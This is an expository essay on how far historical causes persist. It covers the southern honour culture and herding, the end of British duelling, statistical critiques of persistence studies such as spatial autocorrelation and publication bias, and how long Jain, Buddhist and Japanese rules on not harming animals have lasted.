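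The southerners were mostly from well-off families and had chosen to study in the North, so they may have been less attached to the code than other southerners. But they were a minority at Michigan, which could have made them more sensitive to an insult. Cohen and colleagues thought it would be important to repeat the study at a southern university. Even if the results hold, they don't show that herding was the reason southerners in the 1990s reacted differently.

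### The dispute over herding counties

If herding explains violence in the South, the violence should be highest where people once kept livestock instead of growing crops. Nisbett and Andrew Reaves argued that homicide rates among rural whites fit this pattern, and *Herding and Homicide* (Chu, Loftin and Rivera, 2000) re-examined the claim. Rural homicide rates are difficult to compare because each county has so few homicides. In a county with 5,000 white men, a single killing moves the year's rate from zero to 20 per 100,000.

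Later studies did not settle whether herding leads to violence. In *A History of Violence* (2014), the economist Pauline Grosjean reports that researchers had struggled to find a robust link between homicide and the local environment, particular groups of settlers or social organisation, each considered alone. She found no link between livestock per person in 1840 and violence today across the counties she studied. A comparison of homicide rates across countries also found little support for the herding theory, and no consistent evidence that herding matters more in weak states.

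The theory has more support when settlers' origins and livestock are considered together. *Heritage of Herding and Southern Homicide* (Baller, Zevenbergen and Messner, 2009) covers 497 counties and county groups in 12 southern states. It uses the share of churches that were Presbyterian in 1850 as a sign of settlement by the Scots-Irish, the mainly Presbyterian migrants from Ulster. Among places that had more cattle and pigs per person, those with a larger share of Presbyterian churches had more argument-related homicides by white men in recent times. Such killings were rarer where people had depended more on crops. This supports the theory, but adding a second condition after the simpler version has failed also makes the theory easier to fit to the data.

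### Scots-Irish settlers and weak institutions

More than 200,000 Scots-Irish people crossed to America between 1717 and 1775. Grosjean took their share of each county's population from the 1790 census and compared it with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007. With her full set of controls, she found no significant link across all 147 counties with data. In the Deep South, though, each additional percentage point in the Scots-Irish share went with a rate of homicide by white offenders that was about 25% higher. When she compared only counties in the same state, the figure was 18%.

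Those estimates depend on just 39 Deep South counties. Grosjean also gives a standardised effect of 2.13, which seems implausibly large. She apparently calculated it using the spread of Scots-Irish settlement across the whole sample. Using the much narrower spread within the Deep South reduces it to about 0.4, similar to the effects in other persistence studies.

Several checks support the honour-code explanation. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers did not have consistently more robbery or drunkenness, and the extra killings tended to be between acquaintances. German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but their numbers do not predict homicide in the South.

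It is harder to rule out that the most violent migrants chose particular counties. Grosjean used two instruments for this. The first is a county's distance from Shallow Ford, a river crossing in North Carolina on the main route south. The crossing is now undeveloped, so it probably has little effect on modern crime. The second is the number of Scots-Irish settlers, which is less convincing because, if violent migrants favoured certain counties, they would have raised both the number and the share of Scots-Irish settlers there.

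The most interesting result is that the effect is limited to the South, because the settlers do not seem to have been more peaceful elsewhere. Between 1676 and 1800, the Scots-Irish were less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia but 18% of those who committed homicides, and they were about equally violent in both places. Grosjean's explanation is that northern courts and officials later gave people another way to settle disputes, so parents had less reason to teach their sons to fight.

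She tested this with the age of each county's government and the number of newspapers per person in 1840. Scots-Irish settlement is associated with more homicide today only where these measures were low. Newspapers are an indirect measure of law enforcement and may partly reflect trade or education, although she controlled for income and literacy. Weak institutions alone cannot explain the pattern, because counties with equally weak institutions but other settlers did not become as violent.

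If Grosjean is right, people who set up courts and county governments decades after the settlers arrived still had a large influence on whether the honour code survived. The effect is also fading in the South. It was much stronger at the start of the twentieth century and has declined steadily since the early 1980s. Among southerners of Scots-Irish descent, older people hold stronger honour values than younger ones.

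### Herders around the world

The American evidence comes from one region and a few groups of migrants. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern worldwide in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, a working paper that first appeared in 2021. They estimated how much each ethnic group had depended on herding before industrialisation and linked the groups to about 7,000 language groups in 211 countries and territories. They then counted armed clashes between 1989 and 2016, leaving out wars between states.

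Within the same country, groups with a stronger herding tradition had modestly more conflict. Groups one standard deviation higher in dependence on herding scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on the measure of conflict.

Cao and colleagues found that herding was linked to more conflict only after an earlier clash, and made no difference in a year that followed a peaceful one. The effect was largest in the first ten days and had almost gone after about 40. This may help explain why herding societies have more conflict even though a reputation for revenge is supposed to deter attacks. In a similar way, southern students were at least as polite as northerners until someone insulted them.

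The economists also searched about 130,000 descriptions of clashes in Africa for words connected with revenge, and found them in 1,973. A herding tradition predicted whether a group had been involved in these revenge-related clashes, but not whether it had been involved only in other clashes. The descriptions are often brief, so the count must leave out many acts of revenge.

Surveys of about 74,000 people in 75 countries provide more direct evidence about attitudes. People in districts with more herding ancestry were more willing to punish unfair treatment, by about 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of herding ancestry. But the link was weakest for the question specifically about taking revenge. There it was only marginally significant, and it was not significant once the economists allowed for similarities among people in the same country.

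Groups that herded may differ from their neighbours in ways nobody measured. Cao and colleagues argue that, to explain their results, such a difference would have to cause conflict only after an earlier clash, and only conflict motivated by revenge, which they think unlikely. Their reply is good but incomplete, because an earlier clash often means that a war is already under way, and poor roads or absent police could then prolong the fighting and make revenge more common. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that herding and retaliation are associated, but weaker evidence that herding made people more willing to retaliate.

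### The end of duelling in Britain

Honour practices can also disappear quickly. British gentlemen had fought duels since the sixteenth century, and in 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought one with the Earl of Winchilsea over Catholic emancipation. By the middle of the century duelling had almost died out, and the last fatal duel in England, in 1852, was between two French exiles.

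In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks duelling ended when it stopped bringing honour. Newspapers exposed duellists to public ridicule, and when men of lower rank took up the practice, it no longer marked anyone out as a gentleman. Better arguments do not explain the timing. Appiah points out that critics had condemned duelling for centuries as unchristian, illegal and irrational, and that gentlemen who accepted these objections fought anyway.

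The historian Donna Andrew gives more weight to pressure from outside the aristocracy. In *The Code of Honour and Its Critics* (1980), she describes a growing middle-class public that valued religion, commerce and equality before the law, and rejected the idea that gentlemen could live by their own rules. Her account is compatible with Appiah's, since hers helps to explain why opposition to duelling grew over several generations and his helps to explain why the practice ended so suddenly.

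### Why duelling ended so much faster

Weak law enforcement does not explain the difference well. Grosjean's theory fits the American backcountry well, but British gentlemen had courts to protect their property long before they gave up duelling. Killing a man in a duel was murder under English law, though juries seldom convicted. An honour practice can therefore last for centuries under a strong state, as long as the people whose opinions the participants value still expect it.

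Social pressure mattered in both cases, but it may have been easier to reverse for duelling. A gentleman who refused a challenge risked disgrace among a fairly small class, many of whom knew one another and read the same newspapers. Once enough of them thought refusing was acceptable, the rest could refuse too. The army helped in 1844 by changing its rules so that officers could offer or accept an apology without dishonour. No comparable authority could tell men in thousands of southern towns that walking away from an insult was now respectable. This explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to test it.

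Much of the difference may come from what researchers measured. Historians date the end of duelling by when gentlemen stopped fighting duels, whereas Grosjean looked for any remaining difference in homicide between counties. Honour violence in the South also changed quickly if measured by duels, because formal duelling largely died out there after the Civil War, but killings over insults continued. A measure like Grosjean's might show that the attitudes behind British duelling outlasted the duels, since men who no longer fought them may still have taught their sons to resent an insult.

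## How far the statistical findings hold up

Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 articles on the historical roots of modern outcomes in ten leading economics journals since 2001. Most research of this kind compares places, as Dell did with villages, Voigtländer and Voth with towns, and Grosjean with counties. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, and this spatial autocorrelation can make a coincidence look like an effect of the past. The problem matters less for the lifespans of constitutions, which are simple counts, and for Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, which compares narrow wins with narrow losses.

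### Unrelated variables that look related

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily this happens. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square map and gave each town two numbers, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". A computer generated the two variables separately, so neither could have influenced the other. But for each variable, nearby towns had values about as similar as in real data. Conley and Kelly then regressed one variable on the other, and repeated the exercise many times.

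Researchers usually judge such a regression by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate). A value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level, because it should occur only about 5% of the time when there is no effect. In the simulations, 38% of the t-statistics were beyond 2, 21% were beyond 3 and 8% were beyond 4. The cutoff would have to rise to 4.4 for only 5% of them to count as significant.

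This happens because 250 clustered towns contain much less information than 250 independent ones. Suppose 30 towns in one valley all have high values of the historical variable and, by chance, high values of the modern outcome too. That is one coincidence, but the regression counts it as 30 pieces of evidence. In this simulation, the variance of the average across all the towns is about 20 times what it would be if they were independent, so for estimating an average, the 250 towns provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

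Real data often also have broad geographical trends, which the simulation left out. Many things in Italy change steadily from north to south, so any two of them are likely to be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other.

In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly tested 28 well-known studies by replacing the historical cause with artificial noise. For some causes that had seemed significant at the one-in-a-million level, noise explained the outcome better in over a third of the simulations. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

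### Two tests and a corrected regression

Conley and Kelly replace the historical cause in each study with artificial ones that cluster on the map about as much as the real one. An ordinary placebo test would shuffle the real values at random among places, for example by giving Sweden's value to Argentina, which would destroy the geographical pattern that creates the problem. The artificial causes cannot have affected the outcome, so only about 5% of them should be significant at the 5% level. In the median study, using the original method, more than 20% were, which means the original standard errors were too small.

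The synthetic-outcome test keeps the real historical cause and replaces the modern outcome with a geographical trend plus noise. If the cause often predicts these invented outcomes as well as it predicts the real one, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the real correlation reflects a historical legacy or a geographical trend. Of the 30 studies, 14 failed this test in their original form.

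Conley and Kelly then correct the regression itself:

outcome = a + b × exposure + c × controls + d × map surface + error

The map surface rises and falls gradually across the study area. It absorbs large regional patterns, so *b* reflects only the differences that remain. Calculating the standard error involves dividing the map into a few large blocks, usually four. Most places in a large block are far from the other blocks, so the blocks are roughly independent even though neighbouring towns are not. With only four blocks, the t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to count as significant.

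### What happened to thirty leading studies

After the correction, only two of the 30 studies had an effect significant at the 5% level. One linked the Spanish Inquisition to incomes today, and the other linked trust to folk tales in which tricksters are punished. Two more, including the study of medieval pogroms, had effects significant at the 10% level. The results for studies from earlier sections are below. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

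| Link tested | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and secure property | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Urbanisation in 1500 and income today | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| The mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Slave exports and income | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough use and women's work | under 0.001 | 0.18 |
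| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.07 |

Conley and Kelly tested one regression from each study, so the choice of regression matters. For the mita, they used household consumption, which was already less firm than Dell's result on stunting. For the pogroms, they used the Nazi vote, the result that Guinnane and Hoffman's critique damaged most. The p-value for the Nazi vote result rises to between 0.09 and 0.12 in an appendix that varies the number of blocks.

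Conley and Kelly's result for settler mortality is more damaging. They accepted the death rates that Albouy disputes, and the estimated link between mortality and institutions still fell by more than half. The finding on mistrust held up after a simple control for geographical trends but not after the full correction. Extra controls for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria may explain part of that difference.

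If none of the 30 effects were real, we would expect one or two to be significant at the 5% level and three at the 10% level by chance. Conley and Kelly found two at the 5% level and four at the 10% level. But if no effects were real, about half of the p-values would also be above 0.5, and only five are. Some effects may be real but too weak to detect. Alternatively, economists and journals may have already selected the regressions with the strongest patterns, which would lower the p-values even if there were no effects.

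Conley and Kelly say that an insignificant result does not show that history had no effect, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their test is also more likely than an ordinary one to miss a real effect. If an ordinary test with plenty of independent data would detect an effect 80% of the time, a rough calculation suggests that a test with four blocks would detect it only about half the time, even if the estimate were equally precise. This is a good reason not to treat the corrected p-values as refutations, but the findings are still less certain than the original p-values made them seem.

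They also estimated the effects separately in different parts of each map, without most of the original controls. In 18 of 27 studies, the effect in at least one part was opposite in direction to the overall result. Small samples produce some reversals by chance, but this many suggest that a single average can hide large local differences.

### The defence from close neighbours

Voth's *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* replied to Kelly's 2019 work, so it does not address the later corrections. Voth objected that Kelly had tested the first regression in each study, which is usually the simplest. One of the studies found that Protestantism raised literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. In its simplest regression, noise explained literacy better than the share of Protestants did in 56% of simulations. When Voth repeated the test with the study's full set of controls, which compares counties within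 the same district, noise did better in only 1%. He also objected that Kelly had chosen the Nazi vote from five measures of antisemitism. With attacks on synagogues as the measure instead, noise did better in only 2% of simulations.

Conley and Kelly dealt with the first objection by using the regression with the most controls from each table. Their correction mainly made the estimated effect of Protestantism on literacy less certain. The effect shrank by only about 17%, but its corrected p-value was 0.12. They did not deal with the second objection, since they still tested one outcome per study.

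Comparing close neighbours does much to rule out broad geographic trends as the explanation. A gradient running across Germany cannot explain why towns as close as Wertheim and Königheim voted so differently. Nunn and Wantchekon's comparison of people who live outside their group's homeland helps in a similar way, because migration brings people with different histories to the same place.

Comparing households across the mita boundary is a weaker defence against clustering. Households on the same side also resemble their neighbours, so hundreds of them don't amount to hundreds of independent tests. Conley and Kelly warn that modern methods for identifying causes may make estimates look more precise than they are when applied to geographical data, even if the design is otherwise sound.

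*Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (Müller and Watson, 2024) gives a more general reason for caution. Two unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the last one plus a random step, often look strongly correlated. The paper studies the equivalent on a map, called a spatial unit root, where values drift from place to place and have no fixed average to return to. When both variables behave this way, regressions produce false positives even if the researcher clusters the standard errors by region and compares only places within the same region. Voth's defence relied partly on such methods.

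Their remedy resembles the usual one for time series, which is to study changes instead of levels. They subtract from each place's value a weighted average of the values around it, with the nearest places weighted most. The regression then tests whether a place that stands out from its surroundings on one variable also stands out on the other.

In 2020 Voth wrote that a standard correction for spatial correlation was sufficient, but Becker, Boll and Voth (2025), in *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, say that standard corrections fail when the spatial dependence is too strong. To make these methods easier to use, they provide software and a procedure in which researchers test the outcome for a spatial unit root and, if one seems likely, transform both sides of the regression. A journal version, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, followed in 2026.

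Becker and colleagues demonstrated the method on modern American data about which areas offer poor children the best chance of moving up. In their table, 22 local characteristics were significantly related to mobility before the transformation and 14 afterwards, and all 22 estimates shrank. They nonetheless conclude that the method rarely makes a significant result insignificant. A much larger share of results stayed significant than Conley and Kelly found, but this comes from a different method and present-day data. In 2025 Becker and colleagues planned to apply the method to several influential studies, which would be a more direct test of the historical findings.

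### How large the effects are

Jaime Sevilla's review of seven persistence studies appears on the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Its aim was to learn what the studies imply for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a high moral priority. Sevilla checked whether each correlation could be due to a small sample, testing many outcomes, or spatial autocorrelation.

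Sevilla rated only one correlation as strong, five others as moderate, and the one for the plough as weak. The strong correlation is that countries with longer exposure to the medieval Western Church, which discouraged marriage between relatives, are more individualistic today (standardised effect 0.49). Children of immigrants in Europe show a similar pattern, but the study had no natural experiment to establish the cause. Conley and Kelly tested a different link from the same research, between kinship and individualism, and found that it was not significant after their correction (p = 0.28).

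Sevilla combined the seven correlations into a standardised effect of 0.28, an estimate he calls very naive. It is probably too high, because he chose the result from each study that had best withstood his criticism and ignored whether the effects were positive or negative, so opposite effects could not cancel out. The standard error is 0.13, so the average could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.5.

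For effects that a natural experiment suggests are causal, his combined estimate is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.02. That apparent precision comes almost entirely from two of the five estimates he combines, which receive more than 99% of the weight because they have the smallest standard errors.

One of the two is the effect of the slave trade on trust. Sevilla found that this effect was no longer significant when he excluded respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, but he still trusted it because they were a large part of the sample. The other comes from a study of Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages. He did not find robust links between self-government and the outcomes emphasised in the study, so he tried another outcome from its data, whether a city had received a gold medal for resisting fascism in 1943–45. He was only cautiously optimistic about this result.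 The true uncertainty around 0.11 is therefore much larger than 0.02.

Even if 0.11 is right, it is a small effect. In a regression with only two variables, both measured in standard deviations, the outcome's variance of 1 divides into two parts:

1 = b² + variance of everything else

The historical cause accounts for about 1% of the variation when *b* = 0.11 (0.11² ≈ 0.012) and about 8% when *b* = 0.28. Suppose two towns differ by one standard deviation in their exposure to an event that raises trust. With an effect of 0.11, the more exposed town would have higher trust about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the event had no effect. Small average effects can still matter when they reach millions of people, but a founder could not expect to determine how any particular town turned out.

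### Studies that never appear

Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, and this publication bias probably makes persistence look more common than it is. Voth gives witch-hunts as an example. The reasons for expecting antisemitism to last would apply equally to hostility towards women, so places that persecuted more witches should be less supportive of gender equality today. In 2020, Voth knew of no paper showing this and suspected that the link could not be proven. Readers of the journals could not tell whether nobody had looked for the link or whether researchers had looked and found nothing.

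The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. With 20 historical variables and 10 modern outcomes, researchers can run 200 regressions. About 10 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if the places were independent, and about 76 if the data were as clustered as in Conley and Kelly's simulation. Once a pattern appears, researchers can usually think of a reason for it. Voth proposes that they register their hypotheses and variables before they analyse the data. He thinks the risk is lower when a study measures the same trait at both dates, as with antisemitism, because researchers have fewer combinations to try.

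Selection also exaggerates published effects. In a small study, only an unusually large estimate can reach significance, so published estimates tend to be inflated by chance. Sevilla calculated that if the true effect was as small as he expected, a study like the one on the plough would overstate it about ninefold on average. Pooling published results does not remove this bias, so it also affects his estimates of 0.28 and 0.11.

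### Whether effects fade

Sevilla found no clear relationship between the size of an effect and the time since its cause, but seven studies of different subjects were very unlikely to reveal one. The effect may have faded in the Italian cities, where medieval self-government predicted resistance to fascism in the 1940s but not civic behaviour in the 2000s. Sevilla thinks it more likely that these results differ because researchers measured different things.

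Ignoring change over time can also distort the size of an effect. Voth discusses an argument by the economists Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp that this can happen when studies use a modern measurement in place of a historical one. Suppose two colonies began with a two-point gap in the quality of their institutions, and the gap has since shrunk to one point. A researcher who divides today's income gap by one point instead of two will estimate twice the true effect of institutions. Casey and Klemp's correction reduces the main estimate in the settler-mortality study by 45%. One extra point on the index of institutions would then multiply income by about 1.7 instead of 2.6.

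A single modern measurement cannot show how quickly an effect is fading, if at all. An effect of 0.11 five centuries after an event could be what remains of an effect of 0.44 that has halved every 250 years, or it could have been 0.11 from the start. After another thousand years, the first effect would be below 0.01, while the second would still be 0.11. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure the same outcome at several dates. Freitas-Groff did this for state laws and Grosjean did it for homicide in the South, and both found that the effect had weakened.

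## Religious doctrines of non-harm to living beings

Most persistence studies examine unplanned effects. A few religious founders, however, deliberately tried to change how people treat other living beings, and their teachings still have followers about 2,500 years later. Among founding choices, theirs are some of the closest to what people worried about suffering risk hope to achieve.

Four things can survive separately: the text of a doctrine, belief in it, the practice it calls for, and its effect on how many beings people harm. A text can outlast everyone who can read it, and believers can break a rule every day. Even people who keep a rule may do little to reduce harm. For example, people who replace beef with fish may cause more deaths, because one cow yields as much meat as several thousand sardines.

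### Ahimsa and the Jain vows

Ahimsa is the Indian religious principle of not harming living beings. Hindus and Buddhists share it, but Jains have taken it furthest. Jainism took shape in north-eastern India around the fifth century BC, among wandering ascetics, as Buddhism did. Jains believe that every living being has a soul, and that harming others attaches karma to one's own soul and keeps it in the cycle of rebirth.

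Jains rank living beings by how many senses they have:

| Senses | Examples |
|---|---|
| Touch | Plants, and tiny beings in earth, water, fire and air |
| Touch, taste | Worms, leeches |
| Touch, taste, smell | Ants, lice |
| Touch, taste, smell, sight | Flies, bees, scorpions |
| All five | Fish, birds, mammals, humans |

Jainism teaches that harming any living being is wrong, and that harming one with more senses is worse. Monks and nuns take "great vows" that forbid harm even to beings with one sense. They brush insects out of their way, travel on foot and do not cook, since lighting a fire or cutting a vegetable destroys life. Laypeople take "small vows". They must not deliberately kill anything with two or more senses, but they may eat plants, and the vows allow some unavoidable harm from work, housekeeping and self-defence.

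*Jainism and Buddhism as Enduring Historical Streams* (Carrithers 1990) describes the original Jain project as purifying one's own soul through self-mortification, until it exists alone in bliss at the top of the universe. Reducing animal suffering was not the main purpose, but animals benefited because harming them hindered this purification. Later Jains helped animals more directly, for instance by running shelters for sick and abandoned ones.

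### What Jains do now

Jains still follow the dietary rules closely. In Pew Research Center's *Religion in India*, a 2021 report based on a survey of almost 30,000 adults, 92% of Jains described themselves as vegetarian, compared with 39% of all Indians. The report also found that 67% of Jains avoided root vegetables such as onions and garlic, because pulling up the root kills the whole plant. The survey included only 109 Jains, so the margin of error is about 5 points for the first figure and about 9 for the second.

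A much larger government health survey from 2019–21 found similar results. ThePrint's *Nearly 15% Jain men, over 4% Jain women eat non-veg* reports that 14.7% of Jain men and 4.3% of Jain women aged 15 to 49 ate fish, chicken or meat. About four years earlier, the figures were 3.5% for men and 8.6% for women. It is hard to see why meat-eating would quadruple among men while halving among women, so the changes may be mostly due to small samples of Jains. The average for the two sexes in the later survey is about 10%, close to the 8% of Jains in Pew's survey who did not call themselves vegetarian.

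Jainism's effect on animals is small because there are so few Jains (4.45 million in India's 2011 census). If 92% of them are vegetarian, and each would otherwise have eaten 5 kilograms of chicken a year (roughly India's average for all meat), their diet spares about 17 million chickens a year, or about one for every 4,000 land animals killed for food worldwide. The true effect could be smaller, since some Jains would have avoided meat anyway, as many of their Hindu neighbours do. Most Jains also consume milk, and dairy farming harms cows and calves.

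### How strictness survived

Scholars often explain the survival of Jainism by the close relationship between its monks and laypeople. Hermann Jacobi, quoted in *Jaina Community*, a social survey, argued that the duties of the two groups differed only in degree. Laypeople therefore had a defined place in the religion, whereas early Buddhists treated them more as friends and patrons of the monks. Padmanabh Jaini, whose views appear in *Jain Journal* (1989), similarly explains why Jainism survived in India when Buddhism largely died out there. He adds that Jains adapted to Hindu influence without losing their separate identity.

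This explanation fits the Shvetambars better than the Digambars, the other main Jain sect. The Shvetambars kept formal lines of succession from teacher to pupil. Carrithers found that the monastic order of the Digambars, whose monks go naked, had almost disappeared by 1900. A handful of ascetics remained in villages south of Kolhapur, and most went naked only to eat. One had initiated himself by taking the vows in front of a statue. The Digambars had also lost their original scriptures.

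Hereditary temple priests, celibate office-holders and laypeople, especially women who took vows to fast, kept the religion going without the monks. In the early 1920s a monk called Santisagar began touring the countryside and revived the order, which had about 100 naked monks by 1990. He also had to persuade some lay Jains to stop drinking and to stay away from village ceremonies with animal sacrifice. Carrithers thinks the revival would not have happened without him, and that the Digambars might otherwise have become Hindus in all but name.

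The Digambar sect's original texts disappeared and its monks' practice lapsed, but enough belief and lay practice remained for someone to rebuild from. Carrithers argues that this should surprise people, since he thinks change is normal for cultures and persistence needs more explanation. The case also weakens the claim that the founders' influence sustained itself, because that influence survived partly because of one man more than two thousand years later, and the Indian nationalism and educated middle class of his time.

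Social separation probably helped as well. *6 facts about Jains in India* (Starr, 2021) reports that 84% of vegetarian Jains would not eat in the home of a friend or neighbour who eats meat. About four in five Jains think it important to stop Jains marrying into other religions, and 72% say that most or all of their close friends are Jain. People who rarely eat with outsiders have fewer chances to marry them, so a strict diet can help keep children in the religion that requires it. But caste has a similar effect among Hindus without such strict dietary rules.

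Strictness alone does not explain why Jainism survived. The Ajivikas, another ascetic movement from the time of the Buddha, were known for severe self-denial and died out completely. The Yapaniyas, a third Jain sect, also died out.

### What strictness cost in numbers

*Sagarmal Jain Abhinandan Granth*, a volume in honour of a Jain scholar, includes an argument that the same strictness saved Jainism from absorption into Hinduism and stopped it from spreading. Strictness might have limited growth because fishermen and butchers could not take even the small vows without changing jobs, and farming was awkward, since ploughing kills creatures in the soil. Monks who refused to travel by cart or ship also could not carry the religion overseas, as Buddhist monks did.

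Jains fell from 0.48% of India's population in 1881 (*Jains in India and Abroad*) to 0.37% in 2011 (Jain Foundation, *Declining Population of Jains*). Colonial India was larger than India is now, so the fall within today's borders was probably steeper. The census may miss many Jains. ISJS's *National Report* (2025), from a school of Jain studies, puts the undercount in two parts of Delhi at 60 to 90%. Even if the true number were twice the official one, Jains would still be less than 1% of Indians.

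Strict rules do not explain all of this. Jains are unusually wealthy and well educated, and such groups tend to have fewer children. The recorded growth rate also swung from 23% in the 1970s to 4% in the 1980s and 26% in the 1990s. Births and deaths could hardly cause such large changes, so some Jains may have described themselves as Hindu in one census and Jain in the next.

### Buddhism and the meat that monks may eat

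The first of the five Buddhist precepts is to abstain from killing living beings, and it applies to laypeople as well as monks. Under the monastic code, a monk who deliberately kills a human being must leave the order, while one who kills an animal has to confess.

Early Buddhist monks lived on donated food, which could include meat. A monk had to refuse meat only if he had seen, heard or suspected that someone had killed the animal for him. In the early monastic texts, the Buddha's cousin Devadatta proposes making vegetarianism compulsory for monks, and the Buddha refuses. Buddhism therefore seems to have allowed meat almost from the start.

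The rule keeps the monk from being responsible for a particular death, but it does not limit how many animals die. Suppose a town feeds 100 monks, and each receives 50 grams of chicken a day from what families have cooked for themselves. That is 1,825 kilograms a year, or about 1,500 chickens. If families buy a little more because they expect to give some away, most of those birds die because of the monks, even though nobody killed any of them for a monk.

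Later texts of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that became dominant in East Asia, rejected the permission. The *Lankavatara Sutra*, translated into Chinese by the mid-fifth century, argues that people kill animals because others will buy the meat, so the buyer shares the blame. It also warns that any animal may have been one's mother in a previous life. The argument about buyers is much closer than the older rule to a standard based on how many animals die.

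### Ashoka's edicts

Several rulers tried to turn non-harm into law. The most famous is Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 268 to 232 BC. He expressed remorse for a war in which, by his own account, 100,000 people died, and he had moral edicts carved on rocks and pillars across his empire.

Ashoka's first major rock edict forbids animal sacrifice, though perhaps only in certain places. It also says that the royal kitchen, which used to kill huge numbers of animals every day, now kills only two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and will soon stop killing these too. The fifth pillar edict, from about 243 BC, protects parrots, bats, turtles and other listed species, along with any four-footed animal that people neither use nor eat. Most farm animals are therefore excluded, but the edict does protect nursing goats, sheep and pigs, and their young up to six months old. Ashoka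 did not ban meat, and he kept his army and the death penalty.

Nobody knows how many of Ashoka's subjects obeyed his restrictions on killing animals. He wrote in a later edict that persuasion had achieved more than regulation. About fifty years after his death, a general overthrew his dynasty and became king. Later tradition credits the general with reviving the horse sacrifice.

The text of Ashoka's edicts lasted much better than the policy. Many of the inscriptions survive, but for centuries nobody could read them, until James Prinsep deciphered the script in 1837. During that time Ashoka influenced people mainly through Buddhist legends about him, which travelled as far as China.

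### Emperor Wu's ban for monks and nuns

Emperor Wu of the Liang dynasty, who ruled southern China from 502 to 549, knew those legends. Around 520 he banned monks and nuns from eating meat and drinking alcohol. *Emperor Wu of Liang's Reinterpretation and Elevation of the Precepts* (Cho, 2025) presents the ban as part of a wider reform of the Buddhist order, through which Wu hoped to combine religious and political authority in himself. The ban did not cover the general population, though he also replaced the animals in offerings to the imperial ancestors with vegetarian food.

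The dynasty fell eight years after Wu's death, but the rule survived. The Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor credits Wu with ending the old permission to eat meat and establishing the vegetarian tradition among Chinese monks and nuns. Chinese Buddhists still expect their clergy to be vegetarian 1,500 years later. No other state ban described here lasted as long while staying as close to what the ruler wanted.

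It is less clear how much depended on Wu. Some Chinese monks had already given up meat, and sutras against it were in circulation, so the norm might have taken hold anyway. But the texts alone were not enough in Tibet, where Buddhists inherited many of the same sutras and most monks went on eating meat, partly because few crops grow on the plateau.

The rule's effect on animals was limited because most Chinese Buddhists were never monks or nuns. Many laypeople avoided meat only on certain days of the month.

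### Japan's edict of 675

In 675, Emperor Tenmu of Japan issued an edict that prohibited eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens (Krämer 2008, *Not Befitting Our Divine Country*). People could still eat wild boar and deer, although the government restricted when they could hunt them (Uchiyama 1992, *San'ei-cho and Meat-eating in Buddhist Edo*). The edict was much narrower than the 1,200-year ban on meat that people often say Japan kept until it adopted Western customs after the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

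Even the length of the ban is uncertain. Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF, links the edict to the farming season, from April to September. In a widely used English translation, only the rules on traps are clearly seasonal, so the ban on eating the five animals may have applied all year.

Compassion was probably not the only motive. Tenmu was a patron of Buddhism, but Krämer notes that the new central state was also trying to spread agriculture, and cattle and horses were useful on farms. The abstract of *Meat diet and use of milk in the history of Japan* (2008) attributes the prohibition to rulers' orders rather than the spread of Buddhism. If the main aim was to protect farm animals for work, the edict is weaker evidence about how long a doctrine of non-harm can last.

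People from most social classes continued to eat some meat. At San'ei-cho, a site in Edo (now Tokyo), archaeologists found late eighteenth-century bones from at least 97 wild boar and 71 deer in a patch of ground two metres by one. Shops sold game under names such as "mountain whale", and customers said they ate it as medicine. Uchiyama argues that the general aversion to meat became widespread only in the Edo period, which began more than 900 years after the edict. But excavations in and around Edo turned up no cattle bones, so people do seem to have observed the taboo on beef.

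Japan never developed the practice of raising livestock for food, and most people ate little meat before the late nineteenth century. Religious rules may have contributed, but so may a shortage of grazing land. The Japanese also ate fish, so even a successful ban on eating mammals would not necessarily have reduced the number of animals killed.

The taboo did lasting harm to people. From about Tenmu's time, the Japanese came to regard tanners and slaughterers as defiled, and these occupations became hereditary. Some of their descendants still face discrimination.

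The Meiji government reversed the official attitude within a few years. In 1871 it ended the hereditary groups' monopoly on the meat and leather trades, and in 1872 it publicised the emperor's first meal of beef. That same year it stopped enforcing the rules against Buddhist clergy eating meat and marrying, and most Japanese priests now do both. Krämer cites the historian Nobi Shoji, who thinks meat became popular so quickly only because many Japanese had already been eating it. But in some remote areas, people did not start eating meat until the mid-twentieth century.

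### The dog shogun

Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, the shogun (military ruler) of Japan from 1680 to 1709, went much further than Tenmu. His Laws of Compassion punished people for mistreating or killing animals, especially dogs, sometimes with death. In 1695 he built kennels for Edo's stray dogs. According to EBSCO's *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi*, the largest eventually held more than 100,000. The laws also protected abandoned children and the sick.

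Krämer counts 66 instructions and takes the number as a sign that people disobeyed them. That is plausible, though some instructions dealt with new subjects instead of repeating old ones. Uchiyama writes that the laws were generally unpopular and turned people against the government.

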